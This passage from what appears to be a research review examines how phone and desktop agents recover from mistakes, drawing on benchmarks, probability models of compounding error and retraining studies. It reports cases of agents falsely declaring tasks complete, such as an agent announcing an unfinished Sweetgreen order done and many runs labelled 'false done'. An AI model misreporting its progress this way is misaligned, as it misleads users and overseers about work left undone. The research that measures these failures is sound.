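The agent under test takes over just before the first error, just after it, or one action after that. It gets the phone as the original agent left it, along with a list of past steps presented as its own. The list describes what the original agent did but not why, and leaves out words such as "error" and "mistake". On Larkstay, the list might end with a tap on "Reserve" while the screen shows the rival's form. To recover, the agent has to trust the screen over a list that reads like normal progress.

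The test counts only complete success, so an agent that returns to Larkstay but then books the wrong nights fails, as does one that never notices the rival's logo. The table gives success rates in per cent for three general-purpose models, a specialised one, and MobileRun, a framework that organises a model's work on a phone. The last two columns cover the 65 cases that could be recreated by replaying the original actions. The researchers set up the other 15 from saved copies of the phone's state.

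| Agent | Clean start (80 cases) | After the error (80) | Just before the error (65) | After the error (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.3 | 30.0 | 36.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 47.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (specialised) | 56.3 | 40.0 | 47.7 | 36.9 |
| MobileRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 64.6 |

Agents that do well from a clean start don't always recover well from an error. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same from a clean start but ten points apart after the error. Small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference, because the same model's score varied by between 2.5 and 8.8 points across four runs of the test.

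The drop from a clean start combines the effect of the error with the effect of taking over a half-finished run that another agent planned. Comparing results from the checkpoints just before and just after the error better isolates the error's effect. In that comparison, Qwen3-VL-32B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B each lost almost 11 points, and MobileRun lost nothing.

Starting from a half-finished run can also help an agent, since some of the work is already done. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 10 of the 80 tasks from a clean start but 19 when it started after the error. It can't be better at recovering from mistakes than at the tasks themselves, so some of those 19 successes must be due to the work already done.

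Some errors were much harder to recover from than others. Lim and colleagues suggest that a slip, such as entering the wrong time, leaves the plan intact, so the agent can redo the step, whereas after a wrong turn it must first realise that it is heading the wrong way. Agents recovered most often from the errors of the three models with the largest share of slips. Two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, recovered from none of the 19 errors of their own that they faced, though other agents recovered from some of them. Agents may find their own mistakes unusually hard to see, but 19 cases are too few to be sure.

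### Does reasoning help?

In AndroidFlux, writing out reasoning before acting helped some models and hurt others, although it might be expected to help an agent notice when its record doesn't match the screen. After the error, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate from 27.5 to 45.0 per cent and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's from 32.5 to 37.5. But it lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's from 30.0 to 17.5 per cent and Gemini Flash 3.0's from 41.3 to 27.5.

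Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They think reasoning helps if the model learnt to reason through reinforcement learning on interfaces, and that general reasoning skill doesn't carry over. An exception in their fuller results is GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which fell from 40.0 to 30.0 per cent with reasoning, although it is from the same family as one of the models that improved.

The effect may also have little to do with recovery, because the reasoning version was worse at operating the phone in general. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 11.3 per cent of the tasks from a clean start with reasoning, compared with 36.3 per cent without it. Still, the results show that turning on reasoning does not reliably help an agent recover.

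### The software around the model

The MobileRun framework made a much larger difference. On its own, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 27.5 per cent of the tasks after the error, compared with 67.5 per cent within MobileRun. On the larger set of 312 cases, its success rate rose from 39.7 to 67.0 per cent. Lim and colleagues say frameworks help because they make the model reassess the state of the phone and revise its plan as it goes.

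This is probably the most encouraging result in either study, because the underlying model stayed the same. But MobileRun improved performance from a clean start almost as much, from 40.0 to 78.8 per cent, so most of its benefit isn't specific to recovery. The comparison also somewhat overstates that benefit, because Gemini Flash 3.0 scored 27.5 per cent with reasoning but 41.3 per cent without it.

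Results also differed between frameworks. FinalRun, which also used Gemini Flash 3.0, completed 66.3 per cent of the tasks from a clean start but 43.8 per cent after the error. The researchers did not test the frameworks with individual parts removed, so it is unclear which part of MobileRun mattered.

### Rewinding or supplying one correct action

Lim and colleagues also compared two ways of helping an agent after an error. One is rewinding, a form of rollback that returns both the phone and the agent's history to just before the error. In the other, the researchers leave the error in place, perform one good action for the agent and let it continue.

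They measured the benefit of rewinding as the difference in success between starting just before the error and starting just after it. For the single action, they compared agents that continued after the first step of another agent's successful recovery (a "good" action) with agents that continued after the first step of a failed attempt (a "bad" one). The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over 18 agents on the larger set of cases.

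| Steps taken before the error | Gain from rewinding | Gain from a good action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.76 | −1.01 |
| 4 to 6 | 7.67 | 7.55 |
| 7 or more | 3.41 | 5.86 |

Rewinding helped most after early errors, where a good action made no useful difference. After late errors, a good action helped more than rewinding. The shift between the earliest and latest errors was 12.22 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8) and appeared in 17 of the 18 agents. In the longest runs it was only 3.29 points, which could easily have been chance.

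Lim and colleagues attribute the pattern to the length of the history. Early in a run, the agent can easily try again and has little to confuse it. Later, it has a long record, and being given the right next action helps it more than another chance to think. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

The two gains are also not quite comparable, because a good action probably looks more helpful when compared with a bad one than with no help at all. The figures support the change with timing more firmly than the claim that one good action helps more than a rewind after a late error.

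Both remedies require knowing that an error has occurred, and either where it happened or what the agent should do next. The experiment supplied this information, but an agent that mistakes the rival's form for Larkstay's has none of it. Rewinding a live website is also harder than rewinding a simulated phone, as Bang and colleagues point out.

### Noticing the error and repairing it

Neither ReTRACE nor AndroidFlux directly measures whether the agent noticed the error. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this separately from task completion for six agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. They collected 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks that often involve several applications, and identified the mistake that caused each failure. An agent then took over at a point 0 to 25 steps after the mistake, again without a warning.

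No agent noticed more than 44.0 per cent of the errors, however early or late it took over. Even with three attempts at each task, no agent completed more than 25.5 per cent of the tasks. Kimi-K3 noticed at most 18.5 per cent of the errors in its own failed runs, although it completed 66.9 per cent of tasks in an existing benchmark from a clean start. The recovery and clean-start figures aren't directly comparable, because the recovery tasks were longer. The researchers had made them by joining several of that benchmark's tasks together.

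In one of these runs, a user asked for his usual order from the salad chain Sweetgreen. At step 3, Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history, which it needed to identify the usual order. It continued anyway, and at step 43 it falsely reported that the task was complete.

Late takeovers matter because many errors are not obvious at first. About 78 per cent of the errors that Hu and colleagues labelled became evident only three or more steps after they were made. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested shorter delays on desktop tasks and found that agents succeeded less often the later they took over.

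### Do specialised agents recover worse?

ReTRACE and AndroidFlux seem to disagree about agents trained specifically to operate interfaces. ReTRACE (Bang et al.) finds that these agents are poor at restoring earlier states, and suggests that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back. AndroidFlux (Lim et al.) concludes that specialised agents are generally more robust around the first error.

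Part of the disagreement comes from how each test defines recovery. Suppose an agent on the rival's site types in Larkstay's address, searches for the hotel again and books the room. It would pass AndroidFlux but fail ReTRACE, because it never stopped at the target state. Training an agent to keep working towards the goal could therefore raise its AndroidFlux score and lower its ReTRACE score.

The platforms also differ. Android has a general "back" action, which AndroidFlux makes available to every agent and which often undoes a wrong step. On a desktop, the agent may have to close a window in one program and undo an edit in another. ReTRACE's sabotage also takes the agent somewhere unrelated to the task, while an agent's natural first error may leave it one tap from the right screen.

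The choice of models matters even more. ReTRACE tested only two specialised agents, and the very poor results come mainly from one of them, EvoCUA-32B. Even with explicit instructions, EvoCUA-32B restored at most about 4 per cent of states in the short test on OSWorld, though it restored 14 to 20 per cent on Windows. The other specialised agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, restored roughly 27 to 32 per cent on OSWorld with explicit instructions. Without them, it restored 7 to 12 per cent, similar to the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the only agent that appears in both studies, and its result in AndroidFlux was also weak, at 19 successes out of 80.

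AndroidFlux's figures give only limited support to its conclusion about specialised agents. Lim and colleagues compare GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which recovered in 40.0 per cent of cases, with three general-purpose models that recovered in 27.5 to 30.0 per cent. Other general-purpose models did better than GUI-Owl, including Gemini Flash 3.8 at 53.8 per cent. On average, general-purpose models recovered in 35.6 per cent of cases, specialised agents in 30.8 per cent and frameworks in 46.7 per cent. These averages exclude the agents that made the original errors.

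The error also reduced success more for specialised agents than for general-purpose models. Average success across the 11 specialised agents in the full results fell from about 41 per cent from a clean start to 30 per cent after the error. Across 12 general-purpose models, it fell from about 36 to 34 per cent. The general-purpose group includes large commercial models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training. Among models with 8 billion parameters, the two specialised ones scored 35.0 and 40.0 per cent after the error, ahead of the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B at 28.8.

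The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Specialised training seems to help small models operate a phone, and they keep some of that advantage after an error, but the training doesn't make them especially good at recovering. Whether it damages recovery is still unknown. Bang and colleagues did not compare EvoCUA-32B with the same model before its specialised training, so its poor results could have another cause.

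Specialised models also did badly in an older test. Jandial, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fine-Grained Planning Abilities of VLM Web Agents*, gave 19 open vision-language models simple web forms that already contained an error, such as a wrongly ticked box. The models had to choose which of four plans would complete the form correctly. Most were right less than half the time, while people were right 99.2 per cent of the time. The best specialised model scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. The specialised models were also bad at following instructions in general, so the multiple-choice format may have lowered their scores. All 19 models are now old.

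Qwen2-VL-72B, the best model in that test, made one mistake that better visual perception would not have prevented. The task was to select an option and enter −2 in the first text box. The model wrote that −2 was already in the third box and concluded that nothing was left to do.

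## Why a false belief compounds over a long run

The agent on newegg.com never discovered that it was on the wrong page, even though agents get a new observation at almost every step. Probability theory helps explain how a false belief can persist despite contrary evidence and why it does more harm in a longer run.

### Weighing evidence about the page

When an agent can observe only part of the state, it can keep track of the rest by giving every possible state a probability. After each action and observation, it revises these probabilities:

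*b*ₜ₊₁(*s*′) = η · *O*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *s*′, *a*ₜ) · Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ₜ) · *b*ₜ(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible state before the action, *s*′ is a possible state after it, and *b*ₜ(*s*) is the probability that the agent assigns to *s* at step *t*. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ₜ) is the chance that action *a*ₜ turns *s* into *s*′, and the sum Σₛ adds up all the ways of arriving at *s*′. *O*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *s*′, *a*ₜ) is the chance of then observing *o*ₜ₊₁. The factor η scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

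If *T* allows for misclicks, the agent gives the wrong page a small probability as soon as it clicks, and a surprising screen can then raise that probability. But if *T* gives misclicks no chance at all, the wrong page starts at zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it because each update multiplies the previous probability.

The rule is easier to follow with only two possible pages. Suppose an agent has entered a shop's address and is 95 per cent sure that the shop's site has opened rather than a search engine's page. Its odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the shop's site. With each new piece of evidence, the agent multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is on the shop's site than on the search engine's. The numbers in the table are invented.

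| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | New odds on the shop | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| The page has a search bar | 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| The shop's logo is missing | 1/19 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A note in the agent's record: "I am on the shop's site" | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Another such note | 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The search bar doesn't change the odds because both pages have one. The logo is 19 times more likely to be missing on the search engine's page, so its absence brings the odds to even, and the agent should stop and check which page it is on. But then it counts two of its own notes as new evidence and becomes 90 per cent sure again that it is on the right page.

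Counting the notes as evidence is a mistake because the agent based them on its original belief, which the starting odds already include. A note can contain real evidence, such as a web address that is no longer in view, but the agent should count that evidence only once.

Double counting gets worse over a long run because the agent keeps writing notes. Five notes after the missing logo would raise the odds to 243 to 1. Another clue as strong as the logo would then lower them only to about 13 to 1, and the agent would probably carry on.

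Language models don't calculate odds like this, so the example shows only how a belief could outlast good evidence against it. Mouseli and Moayedi's file-moving agents did behave similarly, though. They moved a locked file more often when the prompt included their outdated notes.

### Error rate and recovery rate

A second simple model shows what persistence costs. At each step, the agent is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes wrong with probability *e*. If it is off track, it gets back with probability *r*. An agent that starts on track is still, or again, on track after *n* steps with probability

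*r*/(*r* + *e*) + (*e*/(*r* + *e*)) · (1 − *r* − *e*)ⁿ

The first term is the level at which errors and recoveries balance in the long run. The second is the remaining effect of the agent's good start, which shrinks as the run goes on. The table gives the chance of being on track for an agent that goes wrong in 2 per cent of steps (*e* = 0.02). These figures are also illustrative.

| Chance of recovery per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
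|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 48% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

After ten steps, an agent that never recovers from a false belief does almost as well as one that recovers a tenth of the time, but after 200 steps the agent that never recovers is nearly always lost. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore fail to show a large difference in how often agents recover.

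A false belief mainly lowers the recovery rate, *r*. To recover deliberately, the agent has to notice the error and then repair it, so *r* is roughly the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance that a repair works. An agent whose repairs work half the time has an *r* of 0.5 if it notices every error at once, but only 0.01 if it has a 2 per cent chance of noticing at each step. When *r* is very low, raising it can help more than avoiding errors. Starting from *r* = 0.01, halving the error rate raises the 50-step figure from 48 to 68 per cent, while increasing *r* to 0.1 raises it to 83 per cent.

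The model assumes that both rates stay the same throughout the run and that a recovery undoes all the damage. Neither assumption holds in real runs. An agent may become less likely to notice an error as its notes pile up, and the rival booking site still has the guest's email address after the agent returns to Larkstay. Measured recovery rates can't simply replace *r*, because most cover the rest of a run rather than a single step.

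*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete if it can't recover from mistakes. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing the task falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 98 per cent accuracy per step, the chance falls to 50 per cent after about 34 steps, and at 99 per cent, after about 69. This one-point improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it roughly doubles the length of task the model can manage.

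### Learning only from correct runs

The two-state model assumes a low recovery rate. Ross and Bagnell (2010) offer one explanation for it in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They studied programs that learn by copying what an expert does in each state. Ordinary measures of a program's accuracy assume that it will face the same kinds of examples in use as in training. This assumption fails for an agent because its actions determine what it sees next. After one error, it may be in a state that the expert never visited, where its training doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour.

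Suppose the agent chooses wrongly with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the run has *H* steps. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) reports Ross and Bagnell's result that the total loss can grow with the square of the run's length, up to the order of ε*H*².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the reasoning. An agent that can't get back on track loses all *H* steps of a run if it errs at the first, *H* − 1 if it errs at the second, and so on down to one if it errs at the last. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the expected loss is about ε*H*²/2 steps as long as errors are rare. With one error per 1,000 steps, a run of 10 steps loses about 0.05 steps on average and a run of 100 steps loses about 4.9. The longer run has ten times as many chances to go wrong, and each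 error spoils about ten times as many steps. The growth eventually slows because a run can't lose more steps than it has.

This is an upper limit on the loss, and many tasks lose less. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that later theory, including *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), has identified settings in which the guarantee doesn't get worse with length. The loss can also grow more slowly with DAgger, a method in which the expert shows the learner what to do in states the learner reached by itself. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger replaces *H*² with μ*H*, where μ reflects how much a single mistake adds to the loss when the expert takes every step after it. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, μ may be as large as *H*, and DAgger loses its advantage.

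The result doesn't transfer directly to current web agents. Their underlying models were trained on a great deal of text about mistakes, and developers train many of them by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. The result applies better to agents trained only on demonstrations, such as AutoUI, which tended to get stuck after an error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still lists the lack of training on a program's own errors as a limitation of all forms of simple imitation.

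The theory concerns an agent in an unfamiliar state, like the one that opened the phone's voice-input screen and never left. The rival's booking form is misleading rather than unfamiliar, and the agent knows exactly how to fill it in. A set of correct runs lacks examples where the record is wrong, because "I pressed Reserve" is always followed by Larkstay's form. An agent that only imitates such runs therefore never learns to doubt its record.

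### Errors in the context lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They used a deliberately easy task that was text-only and required no planning. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model was given a word from the list and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

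All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, its chance of avoiding an error would have stayed above 50 per cent for about 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen during the run.

A model might get worse simply because its input grows longer. To separate this from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward in the total can't explain the results. For example, a model that had reported 40 instead of 45 and then correctly added 10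 would get credit for answering 50.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models coped better with length alone, and very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they too got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake. When they showed one model only the most recent turns, it kept going for longer.

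By contrast, when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not have this effect. The paper gives two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the reasoning models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or removing their reasoning from earlier turns may help.

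If the removal is what matters, web agents may not get the full benefit, because some keep their recent reasoning in the record. Reasoning doesn't reliably help on phones either. In AndroidFlux, it improved some agents after an error and made others worse. An agent adding numbers also has everything it needs in its input, whereas one on the wrong website may have to open another page to discover its mistake.

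Evidence from a more realistic setting is weaker. Sinha and colleagues estimated from other researchers' labels for failed runs that 33 per cent of failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled the effect they had found. Their criteria included misjudged progress, but also plans that had become too long or illogical because of earlier errors. In the WebShop example they quote, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results, but it may not have falsely believed that it had found the product.

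### Joining short tasks into long ones

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, HORIZON, to lengthen tasks in a controlled way and measure how success changes as tasks get longer. They tested agents on websites, in a command-line system, in databases and with a simulated robot. For the web, they joined several tasks that GPT-5-mini had already completed into one. An agent might have to report what customers say about a brush, then find the totals of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order.

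Success on the web fell sharply after only a few tasks were joined. Across all lengths, agents completed 185 of 767 web runs, or 24 per cent. Selection probably explains part of the drop, since a model that completes a task once won't necessarily complete it again. The result is still poor for combinations of tasks the model was able to complete.

The robot results show why a drop in success on longer tasks is weak evidence of false beliefs. Each model wrote a complete plan in advance and the simulator carried it out, so the model never saw the result of any action and could not mistake a failed step for a successful one. Yet the GPT model's success rate fell from 93 per cent on the shortest tasks to 41, 26 and then 7 per cent as the tasks got longer, and the Claude model's fell from 96 to 4 per cent.

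HORIZON's "environment" failure category covers outside disturbances, such as a pop-up, and an agent's failure to notice whether the environment has changed, such as believing that a page has opened when it hasn't. Wang and colleagues argue that mismatches between belief and page matter more in long tasks, because a single undetected one can misdirect many later actions.

An AI judge assigned 11.3 per cent of web failures to this category and 74.9 per cent to planning errors. The first figure includes ordinary disturbances and leaves out false beliefs that the judge put elsewhere, for example under "false assumption", so it isn't a rate of false beliefs. Another category, for early mistakes that persist and distort later steps, sounds much like the compounding described here. The judge used it for none of the web failures and only 0.1 per cent of those in the command-line system. Compounding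 may be rare, or the count may be low because the labelling rules favour the immediate cause at the point where a run goes wrong, so the labels tend to capture the original mistake and miss its persistence.

These shares also combine tasks of all lengths, so they can't show whether mismatches become more common in longer tasks. The judge agreed well with a human labeller, but the comparison covered only 40 runs. The paper is inconsistent about which GPT and Claude models it tested.

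One of the paper's examples shows how a long run could produce a false belief without a misclick. An agent adds laundry detergent to a wish list, sees it there, and goes to look up a cancelled order. After reading the order's total, it decides it still has to add a detergent and starts searching again. This is the reverse of hallucinated progress, because the agent has forgotten a step it completed. The example is best taken as an illustration, since Wang and colleagues say they composed scenarios from failure patterns in published analyses.

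*Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in agents that work with folders of documents, recordings and images. As the record grows, facts about what is done and what remains become scattered through it. The agents then reinspect the same files, or stop too early or too late.

### Tasks that take people hours

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the OSWorld benchmark, contains 108 desktop and web tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim travel expenses by following a written guide, matching receipts with bank charges and dealing with an email that arrives halfway through. Agents see only screenshots and have up to 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in full, grouped by the time a person was expected to need.

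| Expected time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Long tasks are clearly harder, though the groups are small. A model with a 10% chance of completing each of the longest tasks would still fail all 17 about one time in six.

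The pattern doesn't fit a constant rate of errors that are never repaired. If GPT-5.5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 24 per cent success rate on the shortest tasks would imply at most 6 per cent on tasks of 90 minutes or more. It completed 16.7 per cent of the tasks of 90 to 137 minutes, so something other than length must have caused many of the failures on short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* points to moving pop-ups and edited images, which agents often mishandle even though people find them easy.

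Length also matters because of the scoring. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes all its checks, and tasks have 27 checks on average. An agent that passed each check 97 per cent of the time, independently, would complete only 44 per cent of tasks with 27 checks, even if it was never wrong about which page it was on.

A separate analysis of the runs provides evidence about the agents' beliefs. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, and people checked the labels. Between 75 and 83 per cent of each model's runs were labelled "premature stop / false done". This label overstates hallucinated progress because it covers not only agents that declared an unfinished task complete, but also those that stopped with unresolved doubts or without checking enough. GPT-5.5 completed only 14 of the 108 tasks, and the step or time limit substantially affected just one of its runs, so it must have chosen to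 stop in nearly all its failures.

The models spent less than 7 per cent of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them. Since most of the runs failed, this suggests that many errors went unnoticed. It isn't proof, because *OSWorld 2.0* reports that some agents noticed a problem and continued anyway. Most runs, including 91 per cent of Opus 4.7's, also contained repeated attempts at recovery that failed.

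Some beliefs in these runs were true at first and became false later. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers while the agent was working, but it continued under the old rules. In a booking task, a pop-up moved while the agent was deciding what to do, so the agent clicked where the close button had been. In the belief formula, *T* should allow for changes that the agent didn't cause. Longer runs will have more of these changes, and an agent that never rechecks an old fact can't find out that it has become false.

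### Scores of newer models

Models have improved quickly on these tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are almost certainly partial scores, which give credit for each check passed. The best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent.

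Scores for complete success are lower. Opus 4.8 reached 20.6 per cent in the original paper, and the best result on Steel.dev's leaderboard is 32.0 per cent, for Muse Spark 1.3. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. The exact gains are uncertain because, as Steel.dev warns, Anthropic changed some tasks and their grading for that run, OpenAI has used an offline subset of the tasks, and the benchmark changed between June and August.

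Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports results for still newer models on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of long professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5 per cent of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 46.9 and Qwen 4 46.7. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, only about a third of the exam's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

Higher scores mean that agents now complete more long tasks, but we can't tell from the scores whether agents hold fewer false beliefs. In the two-state model, an agent that has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 1 per cent chance of recovering at each step is on track 48 per cent of the time after 50 steps. An agent that has a 1.5 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers is on track 47 per cent of the time. The two would score almost the same on a benchmark with 50-step tasks, but after 200 steps the first would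 be on track 33 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent.

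## Why telling the agent to retry or check often fails

A developer whose agent keeps losing track of its page may well start by adding an instruction such as "if a step fails, try again" or "check your work before you finish". The retry instruction does nothing for an agent that mistakes the rival's booking form for Larkstay's, because the agent believes the step succeeded. *GUI-Reflection* (2025), a paper on training screen agents to correct themselves, calls recognising the mistake the first step of any correction.

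Telling the agent to check at least makes it look again, but this helps only if it finds something it hasn't already misread. According to the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a check needs evidence of what happened after the action and an independent account of what should have happened. If the agent takes another screenshot of the rival's form and asks itself whether a booking form is open, the check passes. Comparing the page's web address with Larkstay's would reveal the mistake.

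BreakingWeb's text-based agents had an instruction to check, yet most of their failures were still belief failures.

### An empty note and an unset filter

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) compares several ways of correcting an agent that holds a false belief. The agent, a 35-billion-parameter model called Holo3-35B-A3B, sees the current screenshot and a text list of its recent actions, and chooses one action at a time. It worked on copies of LinkedIn, the job site Indeed, the freelance marketplace Fiverr, the hiring platform Mercor and the e-commerce company Shopify. Software reset each copy before every run and graded the result from the site's database and activity log, so nothing the agent wrote could affect the grade.

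On LinkedIn, the agent had to send someone a connection request with a note. It clicked "Send" while the note was still empty, reasoning that "I already typed the note". On Indeed, it never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it believed that "the Remote filter is enabled". Both mistakes are hallucinated progress. On Fiverr, the agent made the opposite mistake. After placing the correct order, it sometimes didn't realise that it had, and carried on until it had ordered something else as well. The agent attempted each site's task six times. It succeeded four times on Fiverr and never on the other sites.

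Sahu and Pandey first tried a fixed instruction. On the LinkedIn note, the agent never produced the right action in about 80 attempts, even when the prompt included an example of it. They then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, look at each screenshot, judge whether the task was complete and recommend the next action. The software added this output to the agent's input as a hint. On Fiverr, the hint corrected the agent's belief. The agent had been writing that a button wasn't visible and that it should scroll, but with the hint it wrote that the page confirmed the order. On Indeed, the agent ignored the hint and kept believing that the filter was on, even when the hint gave the exact coordinates to click.

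The paper's explanation is that "a mistaken percept outranks an instruction". It suggests that hints can correct how an agent interprets a page but not what it perceives there. One site of each kind is weak evidence for that distinction. The Indeed case is still informative because the hint gave the agent coordinates and left it nothing to work out. "Try again" or "look again" would have given it much less information.

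### Retraining the same agent

Next, the researchers retrained the agent to take the action the stronger model recommended at the points where the agent had gone wrong. They tested it on *held-out frames*, screenshots from fresh runs that they had not used for training. The table gives the share of these frames on which the agent chose the right action, as a mean and standard deviation over five separate trainings. It also gives the number of whole tasks completed on the three sites where they measured this.

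| Site | Right action | Frames, before | Frames, after | Tasks, before | Tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr | Stop | 0% | 97% ± 6 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Shopify | Click the merchant-name field | 0% | 71% ± 26 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Indeed | Click the "Remote" filter | 5% | 53% ± 35 | – | – |
| Mercor | Fill in the headline | 0% | 14% ± 4 | – | – |
| LinkedIn | Type the note | – | – | 0 of 15 | 8 of 20 |

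Sahu and Pandey argue that the agent learns an action more reliably when the action leaves it less freedom. Stopping is a single fixed command, a click needs the right position, and the headline needs both the right field and suitable text. But the training method also differed between sites, and only the training for Fiverr and Indeed combined imitation with reinforcement learning. A second agent, Fara-7B, also learnt to stop more reliably than to click (100 against 81 per cent), but on only 11 and 7 frames.

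For Fiverr, they also tested the two parts of the training separately. Imitating the stronger model was enough to make the agent stop on every frame. Reinforcement learning alone never made it stop, because the agent had never tried stopping at that point and so there was nothing to reward. Retrying fails for the same reason if the agent's false belief rules out the right action on every attempt.

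Stopping was correct on every frame in the test, so the 97 per cent doesn't show that the agent learnt when to stop. After training on eight examples, the agent sometimes stopped with the task unfinished, and the researchers needed the stronger model to confirm each stop. The test also recorded only actions, so it can't show whether the agent's beliefs had changed.

The whole-task results are more convincing. On LinkedIn, the missing note was the only thing keeping the agent from completing the task, and retraining raised its successes from 0 of 15 attempts to 8 of 20. On Shopify, the form had other fields to fill in. On Fiverr, the original agent didn't over-order in these runs, so there was no such mistake to correct. The researchers ran extra LinkedIn attempts after seeing an effect there, so their significance test (p = 0.006) somewhat overstates the evidence, but the difference is still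 unlikely to be luck.

The results also call for caution because the study covers few tasks and mostly one agent. In the frame tests, a single model chose the frames, supplied the training answers and set the standard for a right action, so those tests measure how well the agent learnt to agree with that model. The whole-task results avoid this problem because the grades came from the database. Results also varied widely between training runs, with the five runs scoring 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent on Indeed. An earlier draft reported 0 of 14 on this site and concluded that retraining couldn't correct the error, but Sahu and Pandey have withdrawn that claim. They give no count for the hint that the agent ignored on Indeed, so that result needs repeating too.

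### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Doubts about self-checking predate web agents. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes made their answers worse.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. In that study, weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. If web agents are similar, better ones will make fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes will be like taking a rival's booking form for the right one than like clicking in the margin.

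Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because they can't recognise them or because they don't try. He planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. He defines the *blind spot* as

1 − *P*(right answer | own error) / *P*(right answer | user's error)

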